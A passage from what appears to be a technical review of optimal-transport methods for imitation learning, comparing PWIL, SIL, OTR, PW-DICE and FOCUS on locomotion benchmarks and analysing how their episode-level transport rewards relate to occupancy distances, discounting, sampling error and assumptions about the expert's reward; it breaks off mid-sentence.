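PWIL and SIL need the agent to act in its environment throughout training. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this, but it needs a reward for every recorded step. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR) to supply these rewards from a few demonstrations.

OTR computes a Sinkhorn plan between the states of each recorded episode and those of an expert episode. As in SIL, each step's score r is minus its share of the transport cost, but the cost is a fixed cosine distance and nothing in the labelling is adversarial. On locomotion tasks, OTR then converts the score into the reward

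$$5\exp\!\left(\frac{5\,T\,r}{|A|}\right),$$

where T is the episode length and |A| is the number of action coordinates. Any offline algorithm can train on the labelled data. Since the data do not change, OTR has to label them only once, which took about a minute for a million steps.

When there are several demonstrations, OTR compares the recorded episode with each separately and keeps the rewards from the demonstration that gives the highest total. For example, if one expert episode passes an obstacle on the left, at −1, another passes it on the right, at 1, and the recorded episode stays on the left, OTR would keep the rewards from the left demonstration.

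| Method | Treatment of several demonstrations | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PWIL | pools them | 1 |
| SIL | picks one at random | 0 or 2 |
| OTR | keeps the best match | 0 |

OTR does not penalise the episode for passing on only one side, but its labels also give no incentive to reproduce the expert's variety, so a policy that always passes on the left can earn full reward. Zhu and colleagues describe another method, SMMOTIL, which in theory amounts to comparing the learner with a geometric average of the demonstrations. It improved results when demonstrations were diverse. In this example, however, the average of −1 and 1 is 0, which is the obstacle's position.

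Luo and colleagues tested OTR on nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, a collection of benchmarks for offline learning, using implicit Q-learning (IQL) to train the policies. With one demonstration, OTR's normalised scores totalled 685.5, compared with 692.4 for IQL with the true rewards and between 494.9 and 588.5 for three other methods that didn't use the true rewards. With ten demonstrations, OTR's total rose to 694.3. The demonstrations were the highest-scoring episodes in each dataset, so the training data always included the behaviour to be imitated.

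An ablation raises doubts about how much the plan contributed. Luo and colleagues replaced it with a uniform plan that spreads each learner step equally over all expert states, so the reward depends only on the average distance to those states. Scores rose slightly on four of the nine datasets, and the total fell only to 661.0. The largest drop, from 84.8 to 69.8, was on a Hopper dataset. Changing both constants in the exponential from 5 to 1 lowered the score on every dataset and reduced the ten-demonstration total from 694.2 to 646.4. On these datasets, the conversion from cost to reward appears to matter at least as much as the plan. A uniform plan may be less adequate online, where nothing confines the agent to behaviour already in the data.

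In an appendix, Luo and colleagues ran PWIL with IQL on the same datasets, using ten demonstrations. The table adds up the mean scores.

| Data and datasets | OTR | PWIL |
|---|---|---|
| states only, all nine datasets | 694.2 | 5.8 |
| state-action pairs, all nine datasets | 678.9 | 638.0 |
| state-action pairs, without hopper-medium-expert | 592.3 | 605.1 |

PWIL with actions had a higher mean score than OTR on seven of the nine datasets. OTR led overall because of one dataset, hopper-medium-expert, where it scored 86.6 and PWIL scored 32.9.

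Luo and colleagues suggest that PWIL may have failed with states alone because it uses a different solver and cost. That explanation seems incomplete. Plain cloning scored between 18 and 108 on these datasets, and even the uniform plan produced useful rewards. Scores near zero therefore suggest a problem with the scale of the rewards or the implementation, particularly since PWIL's state-only variant learned when it could act in the environment.

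Other methods combine transport with another learning signal. Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT, 2022) adds a behavioural-cloning term to a transport reward. *Match or Replay* (Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal, 2026) uses a score like OTR's without any expert. The agent compares its latest episode with its own best past episode and trains more often on the steps that match it. The method leaves the task's reward unchanged.

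### Solving for the policy and the plan together

OTR calculates rewards and then leaves the policy to a separate algorithm. Primal Wasserstein DICE (PW-DICE, 2024) puts the learner's occupancy measure and the transport plan into one optimisation problem. It needs only states from the expert, plus a fixed dataset of other behaviour that includes actions. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the basic problem is

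$$\min_{\rho,\,\theta \,\ge\, 0}\; \sum_{s,s'} \theta(s,s')\,c(s,s'),$$

where the rows of θ must add up to the learner's state weights and the columns to the expert's. The learner's weights ρ must also satisfy

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} \rho(\tilde s,\tilde a)\,P(s\mid \tilde s,\tilde a).$$

Here p₀ is the probability of starting in each state, and P is the probability of each transition. The condition requires the weight on a state to equal the weight that starts there plus the discounted weight that flows in from other states. Without this condition, the optimiser could copy the expert's distribution even if no policy could produce it.

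The expert robot from the depot example satisfies this condition. With γ = 0.9, its weights are 0.1 on the depot, 0.09 on the corridor and 0.81 on the goal. All weight at the goal comes from the corridor or from waiting at the goal, so it should equal 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.81), which is 0.81.

The cost and conditions are linear in ρ and θ, so for a small environment with known transitions this is a linear program. The policy can then be computed from ρ, as from any occupancy measure. When only recorded data is available, PW-DICE adds penalties related to the KL divergence, which keep the solution close to the data and give a smooth convex dual problem. It then recovers the policy by weighted behavior cloning on the recorded actions.

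Like PWIL, PW-DICE works in primal form and needs no adversary. Its ground cost can be a learned distance that reflects how easily the agent can get from one state to another. With certain settings, it reduces to existing offline methods that match distributions with f-divergences.

### Differentiating through a simulator

PWIL, SIL and OTR all pass their rewards to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that has no model of how an action changes the next state. FOCUS, a method from an October 2026 workshop paper by Cândido Ramos and colleagues, calculates that effect with a differentiable simulator. It needs no expert actions or adversarial network, but it requires a simulator with known derivatives.

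FOCUS runs the policy for 32 steps and compares the resulting state transitions with eight randomly chosen expert segments of the same length. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds a plan for each segment. If ℓ_k is the transport cost to segment k, that segment receives the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\ell_k/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/0.5}},$$

so lowering a segment's cost by 0.5 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7. This reduces the influence of segments from a different part of the stride. FOCUS combines the costs with these weights, converts them into rewards, and differentiates the result through the plans and the simulator to update the policy. A value network estimates the rewards beyond the 32 steps.

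Cândido Ramos and colleagues compared FOCUS with PWIL, OOPS and LWAIL on four locomotion tasks in the DFlex simulator. The hardest, SNU Humanoid, is a lower-body model with 152 muscles. They gave each method eight demonstrations without actions and ran it with six random seeds. The table gives the average return as a fraction of the expert's. The first set of results is after 10 million environment steps (15 million on the two humanoids), and the second is after 2 hours of training on Hopper, 3 on Ant and 6 on the humanoids.

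| Method | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | SNU Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWIL | 0.778; 0.876 | 0.349; 0.362 | 0.398; 0.661 | 0.093; 0.310 |
| OOPS | 0.934; 0.851 | 0.883; 0.234 | 0.010; 0.010 | 0.002; 0.002 |
| LWAIL | 0.823; 0.780 | 0.208; 0.206 | 0.566; 0.547 | 0.008; 0.014 |
| FOCUS, squared Euclidean cost | 0.988; 0.952 | 0.818; 0.835 | 0.816; 0.817 | 0.912; 0.935 |
| FOCUS, cosine cost | 0.983; 0.985 | 0.899; 0.920 | 0.934; 0.872 | 0.894; 0.914 |

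One of the two FOCUS versions had the highest average on every task at the fixed number of steps, although its lead over OOPS on Ant was within the margin of error. The table understates PWIL's performance. For a fixed training time, PWIL had the highest average on all four tasks among the methods without simulator gradients, including a version of DAC without actions.

The PWIL in this comparison differed from the original. It matched state transitions instead of state-action pairs and used SAC instead of D4PG. It also had no expert actions, so it could not use the prefilled buffer that had helped the original on some tasks. The researchers kept every twentieth expert transition and set the reward to 5 exp(−β × cost). For each task, they chose β from 1, 2 and 3 using the same seeds that produced the final results. This favours PWIL, but only slightly, because they tried just three values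 of one constant. Neither they nor Luo and colleagues included SIL.

Most of FOCUS's advantage comes from how it trains the policy. When Cândido Ramos and colleagues gave the same reward to SAC, without simulator gradients, the score on Humanoid fell to 0.215 with the squared Euclidean cost and 0.243 with the cosine cost. PWIL, also using SAC, scored 0.398. It also beat both versions on Ant and scored between them on the other two tasks. With SAC, then, FOCUS's local plans did not produce a better reward than PWIL's.

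The plans did help when gradients were available. With a squared Euclidean cost, FOCUS scored 0.818 on Ant and 0.912 on SNU Humanoid when it used a plan, but 0.459 and 0.582 when it compared the two sequences directly.

Another ablation may help explain why SIL's fixed cosine cost failed. With the squared Euclidean cost and an exponential reward, FOCUS scored above 0.8 on all four tasks. With the negative cost itself as the reward, it scored below 0.01 on every task except Hopper. A fixed cost can therefore work or fail depending on how the algorithm converts it into a reward. The best conversion also depended on the cost, since a logarithmic reward worked better than an exponential one with cosine distance. The low scores may be partly due to the sign, since negative rewards favour short episodes. SIL adds a constant meant to prevent this, so the ablation does not fully explain why SIL failed.

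### The state of the field in 2026

Zhu and colleagues, whose survey mainly covers work up to April 2026, identify a poor ground cost and weak temporal alignment as the main reasons transport rewards mislead an agent. They mostly avoid ranking methods by performance because results depend heavily on the tasks and experimental settings. For example, the OOPS paper reports near-expert performance on every task, but OOPS scored almost zero on both humanoids in the FOCUS comparison.

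Computing a plan for a long episode still takes a lot of computation. On SNU Humanoid, FOCUS spent only 0.7 per cent of its training time computing its eight small plans. But OOPS computed plans for complete episodes with 1,000 Sinkhorn iterations, which may explain why it learned Ant well in 10 million steps but not in three hours. Short segments avoid this computation, but as Cândido Ramos and colleagues acknowledge, they do not ensure that the agent completes all parts of a task in the right order. Their tests covered only repetitive movements, where this matters less.

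Zhu and colleagues also list as an open problem how to handle demonstrations that should not be matched in full. An ordinary coupling has to use all of the expert's mass, so if the expert stumbles for a tenth of the recording, the learner can reach zero distance only by stumbling just as often. Partial transport moves only a chosen share of the mass, such as 90 per cent, and can leave the stumbles unmatched. But it selects what to omit by transport cost alone. If the expert spends a tenth of the recording braking for rare obstacles and the learner never brakes, partial transport can leave the braking unmatched too.

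## What the training reward really minimises

PWIL and SIL both aim to match the learner's state-action distribution to the expert's. Both calculate a transport cost for one learner episode at a time, and the average of these costs is the episode distance. Neither computes the occupancy distance, which is the distance between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures. Computing it would mean combining all of the learner's episodes before comparing them with the expert. The reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the training reward, which is calculated from the transport costs of single steps.

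| | PWIL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy distance | W1 between the occupancy measures | Sinkhorn distance between the occupancy measures |
| Episode distance | from one episode to the pooled demonstrations | from one episode to one random demonstration |
| Training reward | discounted sum of exponentials of greedy costs | sum of shifted negative costs, with a changing ground cost |

Papagiannis and Li write SIL's objective in terms of occupancy measures, but their algorithm averages distances between pairs of trajectories. When Dadashi and colleagues plot W1 during training, they average it over separate test episodes, so their plots also show the episode distance.

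### Why single episodes are farther away

The episode distance is never smaller than the occupancy distance. This follows from the definitions by a short derivation that is not taken from the PWIL or SIL paper.

Suppose that all episodes last T steps and that the learner produces the episode distribution μ_k with probability p_k. The learner's occupancy measure is then the average of the μ_k. Let ν be the expert's distribution and θ_k the best plan from μ_k to ν, and average these plans:

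$$\bar\theta = \sum_k p_k\,\theta_k.$$

The rows of the averaged plan add up to the learner's occupancy measure. Its columns add up to ν, because every θ_k has those column sums. The averaged plan is therefore a coupling of the occupancy measure and ν, and its cost is the average of the separate costs. The best coupling costs no more than this one, so

$$W_1\Big(\sum_k p_k\,\mu_k,\;\nu\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\, W_1(\mu_k,\nu).$$

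The two sides differ when too much mass in one place in some episodes cancels out too little in others.

The same argument works for SIL, where the expert's episode also varies, if the ground cost is fixed. SIL's entropy condition limits the mutual information between a learner point and the expert point it is matched with to at most β. Averaging the plans over independently drawn pairs of episodes keeps it within that limit.

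The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality for convex functions. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to any convex function of the state distribution. They list imitation learning among the problems where the best policy for the averaged distribution can be the wrong one for a few episodes, although their examples use the KL divergence and similar measures rather than W1. With n episodes and S states, they prove that the resulting loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

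$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where L limits how fast the objective can change. For W1 with distances of at most 1, L is 1/2. With two states, ten steps and 95 per cent confidence, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible distance, only after about 10,700 episodes. It shows how fast the loss must shrink, but gives little idea of its size in a particular task.

Mutti and colleagues warn against optimising the average when the result of a single episode matters. PWIL and SIL have the opposite mismatch. They score single episodes, but the occupancy measure determines expected return. A small episode distance guarantees a small occupancy distance, but a perfect copy of the expert may still have a large episode distance.

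### An expert who goes left or right

Suppose the expert goes left in half of its episodes and right in the other half, and stays on the chosen side until the episode ends. The two sides are at distance 1. One learner copies the expert faithfully, another always goes left, and a third spends half of every episode on each side. The distances follow from the definitions:

| Learner | Occupancy distance | Episode distance in PWIL | Episode distance in SIL |
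|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both sides in every episode | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

PWIL's pooled demonstrations are half left and half right. When the faithful copy spends an episode on the left, half of its mass must move to the right. The learner that visits both sides in one episode matches the pool exactly, although the expert never does this. The greedy plan is also the best plan here, so a better solver would not help.

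In SIL, the faithful copy has distance 0 when the randomly chosen demonstration is on the same side and 1 when it is on the other. The learner that visits both sides always has distance 0.5, because half of its mass has to move. All three learners therefore average 0.5. Training the cost network cannot break this tie. The cosine cost between identical pairs is always zero, so the network can only change the cost of moving between the sides, which multiplies all three averages by the same number.

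If the expert goes left in 60 per cent of episodes, both algorithms rank a learner that copies this split below one that always goes left. The first learner's episode distance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while the second's is 0.4. Both methods can therefore encourage the learner to drop the expert's less common behaviour.

This matters more when the expert's episodes differ more from each other. In running tasks, the expert repeats a similar stride in every episode, so each episode resembles the pool of demonstrations. In Reacher, the target moves to a new position for each episode and its coordinates are part of the state, so no single episode can match a pool with 11 different targets. This may be one reason PWIL did worse than DAC on Reacher, though Dadashi and colleagues did not test it. Researchers can estimate the effect before training by computing the average distance from each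 demonstration to the pool.

### OT-GAN's correction

A similar problem arises when image generators learn from small batches of images. Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2021), in *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications*, explain that the average of transport costs over batches is no longer a distance between the full distributions. It can be positive even when those distributions are identical.

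Salimans and colleagues corrected for this in OT-GAN by subtracting the typical distance between two groups from the same source:

$$D^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}[W(X,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[W(X,X')] - \mathbb{E}[W(Y,Y')].$$

Each training step uses two independent groups of real images, X and X′, and two independent groups of generated images, Y and Y′. W is the Sinkhorn distance between two groups. The last term rewards the generator for making its groups differ from each other.

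The same formula can compare episodes. In the left-right example, two random expert episodes are 0.5 apart on average, and so are two episodes of the faithful copy. The other two learners produce the same episode distribution every time, so their episodes are 0 apart.

| Learner | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Always left | 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Both sides in every episode | 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

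With the correction, only the faithful copy scores zero, which distinguishes it from the learner that visits both sides in every episode. The occupancy distance cannot distinguish the two.

SIL's published algorithm omits this correction. Its reward and the cost network's update contain only costs between learner and expert trajectories.

Adding the correction might not be enough. Salimans and colleagues note that the distance between groups must satisfy the triangle inequality "and several other conditions", and a small example shows why the triangle inequality alone is insufficient. Suppose the learner has three equally likely kinds of episode and the expert has three others. Every learner episode is at distance 1 from every expert episode, while different kinds from the same source are at distance 2. The formula gives 2 − 4/3 − 4/3 = −2/3, which is lower than the zero of a perfect copy.

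Larger batches are another remedy in image generation. Fatras and colleagues cite a proof that, as the batches grow, the best generator under the averaged cost approaches the best generator under the true distance. Longer episodes do not have this effect, because the expert stays on one side throughout each episode, but pooling several learner episodes before computing the plan does help. The faithful copy's average distance to the expert's pool falls from 0.5 to 0.12 with ten episodes and to 0.06 with 50. SIL already collects about 50 full-length episodes per iteration, but a single plan for all of them would need a table with 50,000 rows. Pooling also leaves the faithful copy and the learner that visits both sides almost tied.

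### The effect of PWIL's exponential

PWIL converts each step's cost into a reward with an exponential, which changes how it ranks behaviours. A learner with step costs of 0 and 2 has the same total cost as one with costs of 1 and 1. With the simplified reward exp(−cost), however, the first earns 1 + 0.14 = 1.14 and the second earns 0.37 + 0.37 = 0.74. Even a learner with step costs of 0 and 10 would earn more than the second. The exponential flattens as the cost rises, so one very large error can reduce the reward less than two moderate ones.

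With PWIL's constants, a step earns 5 exp(−5δ), where δ is the typical difference per coordinate in standard deviations. A learner that matches the expert exactly on half of its steps and is very far away on the rest averages about 2.5 per step. A learner with the same δ at every step averages 2.5 if δ is log 2 / 5, or about 0.14, and less if δ is larger. The same calculation applies across full-length episodes, so the reward can favour a policy that sometimes fails completely over one that is always slightly off.

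A small average difference still guarantees a high reward. Because the exponential is convex, an average difference of δ gives an average reward of at least 5 exp(−5δ). The reverse does not hold, since the agent can earn half of the maximum reward with an arbitrarily large transport cost. A perfect match would have both the lowest cost and the highest reward, but finite demonstrations make a perfect match unrealistic, so the distortion matters.

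A linear reward would preserve the ranking of full-length episodes by total cost, but the FOCUS ablation suggests that it can be harder to learn from.

### Discounting and episode length

The transport cost counts every step equally, but reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. PWIL's agent uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead for less than 1 per cent.

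Suppose an episode in the left-right example lasts 1,000 steps. The faithful copy earns the maximum reward for the first 500 steps, until it has filled the expert pairs on its side. Even if it earned nothing afterwards, its discounted return from the start would be 99.3 per cent of the return for visiting both sides. At the first step, the discounted return therefore reflects almost none of the difference in episode distance. But the agent also trains on states from later in the episode, where crossing to the other side soon brings a higher reward.

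PWIL's value network may create another distortion. Dadashi and colleagues state that it represents discounted returns between −150 and 150. But a perfect match earns 5 per step, which adds up to almost 500 at γ = 0.99. An agent that stays about 0.24 standard deviations from the expert in each coordinate earns 1.5 per step, which is enough to reach 150. Unless the code rescales the rewards, the network cannot give a perfect match a higher value than a fairly close one. PWIL's high scores suggest that this did little harm on the tasks tested.

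In SIL, discounting could even reward an early fall. SIL adds 2/L to each step's reward and then doubles the result, so a perfectly matched episode earns 4 in total, whether it lasts 80 steps or 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 2.76 for the short episode and 0.40 for the long one, because the short episode's reward comes sooner.

This calculation assumes that L, the trajectory length, is the actual length of each episode. If L is the time limit instead, longer episodes earn more reward and the problem disappears. The paper gives no value for SIL's discount factor, so the size of the effect in its experiments is unclear. SIL learned to run with its trained cost network, but an incentive to fall early could have contributed to its failure with a fixed cost.

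### Rewards that depend on other steps

Dadashi and colleagues describe PWIL's reward as "episodic history dependent", but the policy receives only the current state. This matters even in a task with one state and two actions, left and right, at distance 1, where the expert's pool contains equal numbers of each. Over ten steps, a policy that counts its past actions can choose each exactly five times, for an episode distance of 0. A policy that receives the time step can do the same by going left for five steps and then right for five. A policy that receives only the current state must use the same probabilities at every step. Its average episode distance is lowest, at 0.12, when it chooses left and right with equal probability. The occupancy distance of that policy is already 0, so counting actions or steps helps only because PWIL scores each episode separately.

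*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that this can happen with discounting too. When a convex objective scores single episodes, some tasks require a policy that changes with time, and others require one that remembers earlier events. For objectives that depend only on the occupancy measure, a stationary Markov policy is enough. The paper's imitation example uses squared distance between occupancies rather than W1.

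Santos and colleagues address the problem by extending the state with a record of past visits and planning ahead with a tree search. The equivalent for PWIL would be to add each expert pair's remaining capacity to the state the policy receives. This would take 50 extra numbers for one thinned-out demonstration of 1,000 steps, and 550 for eleven.

SIL has a further problem. Its algorithm computes the plan after the episode, so an action can change the rewards of earlier steps. In this example, the expert's points are again at 0 and 3, and the learner visits 2 first and then either 4 or −1. For simplicity, the example uses the exact plan and ordinary distance.

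| Second point | Cost of first step | Cost of second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Choosing −1 saves 0.5, but the whole saving appears in the reward for the first step. Policy-gradient methods such as TRPO usually credit an action only with the rewards that follow it, so the two choices would receive equal credit. Crediting every action with the whole episode's reward would fix this but make the training signal noisier. PWIL avoids the problem because its greedy plan never changes an earlier assignment.

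### The error from a finite sample

Even a perfect measure of the distance to the demonstrations would not give the distance to the expert's true distribution, because the demonstrations are only a sample. According to Fatras and colleagues, the error of W1 estimated from n points in d dimensions can shrink as slowly as

$$n^{-1/d}.$$

Halving the error then takes 2^d times as much data. In Hopper, the state has 11 coordinates and the action has 3, so d = 14 and the factor is about 16,000. Keeping all 1,000 pairs of a demonstration instead of 50 would reduce the error by only 19 per cent. This assumes independent points, but successive steps of a robot resemble each other, so the real gain could be smaller.

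These are worst-case rates for data that fill all d dimensions. If the data lie on a surface with a lower intrinsic dimension k, covering it to within a distance r takes about r^(−k) points, so the typical gap between n points shrinks as n^(−1/k), however many coordinates the state has. For k above 2, the error of W1 shrinks at the same rate. With k = 3, halving the error takes eight times as much data.

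A robot that repeats the same stride stays close to a closed curve, so the intrinsic dimension k is about 1. The gaps between samples then shrink quickly, but by chance the sample covers some parts of the curve more often than others. This limits the overall error rate to n to the power −1/2, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Neither Dadashi and colleagues nor Papagiannis and Li estimated the intrinsic dimension of their demonstrations.

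The sampling error also means that a fresh episode from the expert would be some distance from the demonstrations. That distance is a useful reference point, because a learner that comes much closer may have copied accidents of the sample or, as in the left-right example, mixed behaviours that the expert keeps separate.

Entropy smoothing can improve the rate. For the Sinkhorn divergence, Fatras and colleagues cite an error that falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. But the constant multiplying this rate contains a term that grows as ε^(−d/2), which is ten million for d = 14 and ε = 0.1. Weak smoothing can therefore lose the advantage at realistic sample sizes.

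SIL uses the uncorrected Sinkhorn distance, so this result does not apply to it directly. Its cost network reduces each state-action pair to at most 30 numbers, which greatly lowers the dimension on Humanoid. But the network is trained to increase the distance between the learner's and expert's samples, so it may also learn chance differences between them.

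## What the methods assume about the expert's objective

PWIL and SIL compare the learner's behaviour with the expert's. Classical inverse reinforcement learning also tries to explain the expert's behaviour by inferring a reward, which requires an assumption about how reward and behaviour are related. PWIL does not make this assumption, and its guarantee on expected return depends instead on how smoothly the unknown reward varies.

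### Optimal, linear and noisily rational experts

The strictest assumption is that the expert acts optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from "observed, optimal behavior" and characterise all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Robot Learning*, derives the condition that enters the algorithm. If the reward depends only on the state and the expert takes action a₁ in state s, then every alternative action a must satisfy

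$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where V(s′) is the expert's expected return from state s′ onwards.

For the robot with the depot, corridor and goal, this means the goal must be worth at least as much as the depot. Suppose the expert is the hesitant robot, which turns back half the time by mistake. If both actions are optimal, the goal and the depot must have equal value. With no reward at the depot or in the corridor, the reward at the goal must be zero, so the condition rules out the true reward.

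Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not require the expert to be optimal. They assume that its reward is a weighted sum of known features,

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s),$$

with unknown weights. For a driver, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and another whether it is in the middle lane. The expected return then depends on the policy only through its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of the features. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It trains a new policy on those weights and repeats until the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the policies then comes within ε of the expert's expected return, whatever the true weights are.

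By reducing behaviour to feature expectations, the algorithm assumes that the expert's reward is a linear function of the listed features. If the expert also cares about something else, the learner's shortfall can grow in proportion to the largest error in that linear approximation.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) keep the linear reward and add a model of the expert's mistakes. In a deterministic environment, they give each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the expert favours paths with higher reward but sometimes takes worse ones. For random environments, they also assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Their algorithm adjusts the reward weights to make the demonstrated paths as likely as possible.

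In a four-step episode, the robot spends either two steps at the goal or none. If each step there is worth θ, an episode that reaches the goal is e^(2θ) times as likely as one that turns back. If the expert turns back in one episode out of ten, this ratio is 9, so θ is about 1.1. The method treats the turns as mistakes and still assigns the goal a positive value. The fitted model spends an average of 1.8 steps at the goal, the same as the expert. In general, the learner's feature expectations at the best weights equal those of the demonstrations, so the learner performs as well as the expert even if the weights are wrong.

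Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 7,403 taxi trips in Pittsburgh withheld from training. Its predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones. A method that looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations clearly better than the alternatives reached 75.3 per cent, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent. Modelling imperfect choices improved the predictions by only a few percentage points.

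### What PWIL and adversarial methods leave out

PWIL finds the nearest expert pairs with capacity left, converts the distance into a reward and updates the agent. It does not require the expert's action to be best, and it uses no list of features or probability model of the expert's choices. The agent is trained to maximise the PWIL reward, but this is not an assumption about why the expert acted as it did.

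Adversarial imitation also avoids most of these assumptions. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that GAIL does not restrict the cost to combinations of a few basis functions. GAIL's derivation begins with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but the entropy term in its objective encourages the learner to act randomly and doesn't require the expert to have chosen by the exponential rule. PWIL assumes less about the expert's objective than the classical methods do, but its advantage over GAIL and SIL is that it needs no adversarially trained network.

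Even the classical methods differ less from later ones than their name suggests. Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes their reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far, while the learner searches for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert. GAIL alternates between similar steps but uses a neural network instead of the weighted features.

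### A guarantee for smooth rewards

PWIL can do without a model of the expert's reward because a small transport distance limits the difference in expected return under many rewards at once. Suppose that the reward r changes by at most L per unit of ground cost, so that |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L d(x, y). Any transport plan between the two occupancy measures pairs the learner's mass with the expert's, and within each pair the reward differs by at most L times the distance. The average rewards therefore differ by at most L times the plan's cost, which is L × W1 for the cheapest plan. Expected return is the average reward per step times T, or divided by 1 − γ in the discounted case, so

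$$|J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)| \le T L\, W_1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad |J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)| \le \frac{L\,W_1}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the robot example, W1 between the expert and the hesitant learner was 5/16, where any two different pairs are at distance 1. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so L = 1, and the bound over four steps is 1.25. The actual difference in expected return is 1.

PWIL measures the greedy cost of single episodes against a finite set of demonstrations. For full-length episodes the average greedy cost is at least as large as the occupancy distance to the demonstrations, and the triangle inequality covers the step from the demonstrations to the expert's true distribution:

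$$|J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)| \le TL\,\big(\text{average greedy cost} + W_1(\text{demonstrations},\,\rho_{\pi_E})\big).$$

A low training cost is therefore useful evidence only if the demonstrations represent the expert well. Training can't reduce the last term.

The derivation also works for a ground cost that is not a metric, as long as the reward changes by at most L times that cost. For SIL, this means that two pairs the cost network maps to the same direction must have the same reward. The set of rewards that the guarantee covers therefore changes as the network trains. If training reached the maximum over all networks and the Sinkhorn distance were still small, the guarantee would cover every reward that is smooth under any cost the network can represent. In practice, SIL takes one gradient step at a time, so the bound holds only for the current cost.

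### Rewards with a cliff edge

The guarantee replaces an assumption about the expert with an assumption about the reward. Suppose a robot drives beside a line on the floor and earns 1 per step on the permitted side and 0 on the other. The expert stays 1 centimetre inside the line, and the learner makes the same movements 1 centimetre outside it. W1 is only 0.02 metres, but over 1,000 steps the expert earns 1,000 and the learner earns 0.

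A reward that jumps at the line has no finite L. If the reward fell steadily over those 2 centimetres instead, L would be 50 per metre and the bound would be 1,000 × 50 × 0.02 = 1,000. This bound is correct but useless, because the learner could lose all its reward and still satisfy it. The error would barely lower PWIL's reward. If positions in the demonstrations had a standard deviation of half a metre and the task had 14 coordinates, as Hopper does, the learner would earn 4.74 per step out of a maximum of 5.

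Falling off a cliff can be less of a problem for these methods than a jump in the reward. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a task called CLIFF, in which one wrong action traps the learner in a bad state for the rest of the episode. A learner that makes this mistake at the start with probability ε loses εT on average and spends a share ε of its time on state-action pairs the expert never visits. If these are at distance 1 from the expert's, W1 is ε and the bound equals the loss. W1 reflects the fall because everything the learner does afterwards differs from what the expert does, whereas crossing the line leaves the robot almost where the expert was.

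The user could add a state coordinate that records which side of the line the robot is on, and give it enough weight in the metric to make the reward smooth. But the user would have to know that the line matters to the expert, which is the sort of knowledge Abbeel and Ng put into their features.

Swamy and colleagues place such choices in a common framework, moment matching. A moment here is the average of some function over the states and actions that a policy visits. If the learner matches the expert's average for every function in a class, and the class contains the true reward, the learner and expert have equal expected return. Xiao and colleagues show how different classes of reward lead to different distances. The table shows three classes applied to the robot beside the line.

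| Rewards in the class | Distance | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| all functions between −1 and 1 | total variation | 2, the maximum |
| all 1-Lipschitz functions | W1 | 0.02 |
| weighted sums of known features | difference in feature expectations | 0, unless a feature depends on the side or position |

Matching in total variation would protect the learner against the jump. But that distance stays at its maximum until the two distributions overlap, so it cannot guide the learner towards the line. The feature method protects the learner fully if a feature records which side of the line the learner is on. Otherwise, it may not protect it at all.

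Estimating feature expectations also takes less data. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem, the number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Estimating W1 can take far more data in high dimensions, because it requires ruling out a difference under every smooth function.

SIL's learned cost could help distinguish the two sides of the line. The expert's pairs all lie on one side and the learner's all lie on the other, so training the network to increase the transport cost may lead it to separate them. A GAIL discriminator could do the same. But neither is given information about whether the line matters, so both would penalise a harmless 2-centimetre offset just as readily.

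In the framework of Swamy and colleagues, PWIL is one of the methods that match reward moments. These methods need to act in the environment, and their worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to T. Methods that match action values, meaning the total reward expected after an action, can work from recordings alone, but their worst-case shortfall grows as T². CLIFF shows that linear growth is unavoidable when matching reward moments, so a better transport solver or training algorithm could not remove it.

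### SIL's Proposition 1

Papagiannis and Li present SIL as a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They build on a result from Ho and Ermon, who add a regulariser ψ, a convex function that makes some cost functions less acceptable than others. Inferring a cost and then training a policy on it is equivalent to minimising

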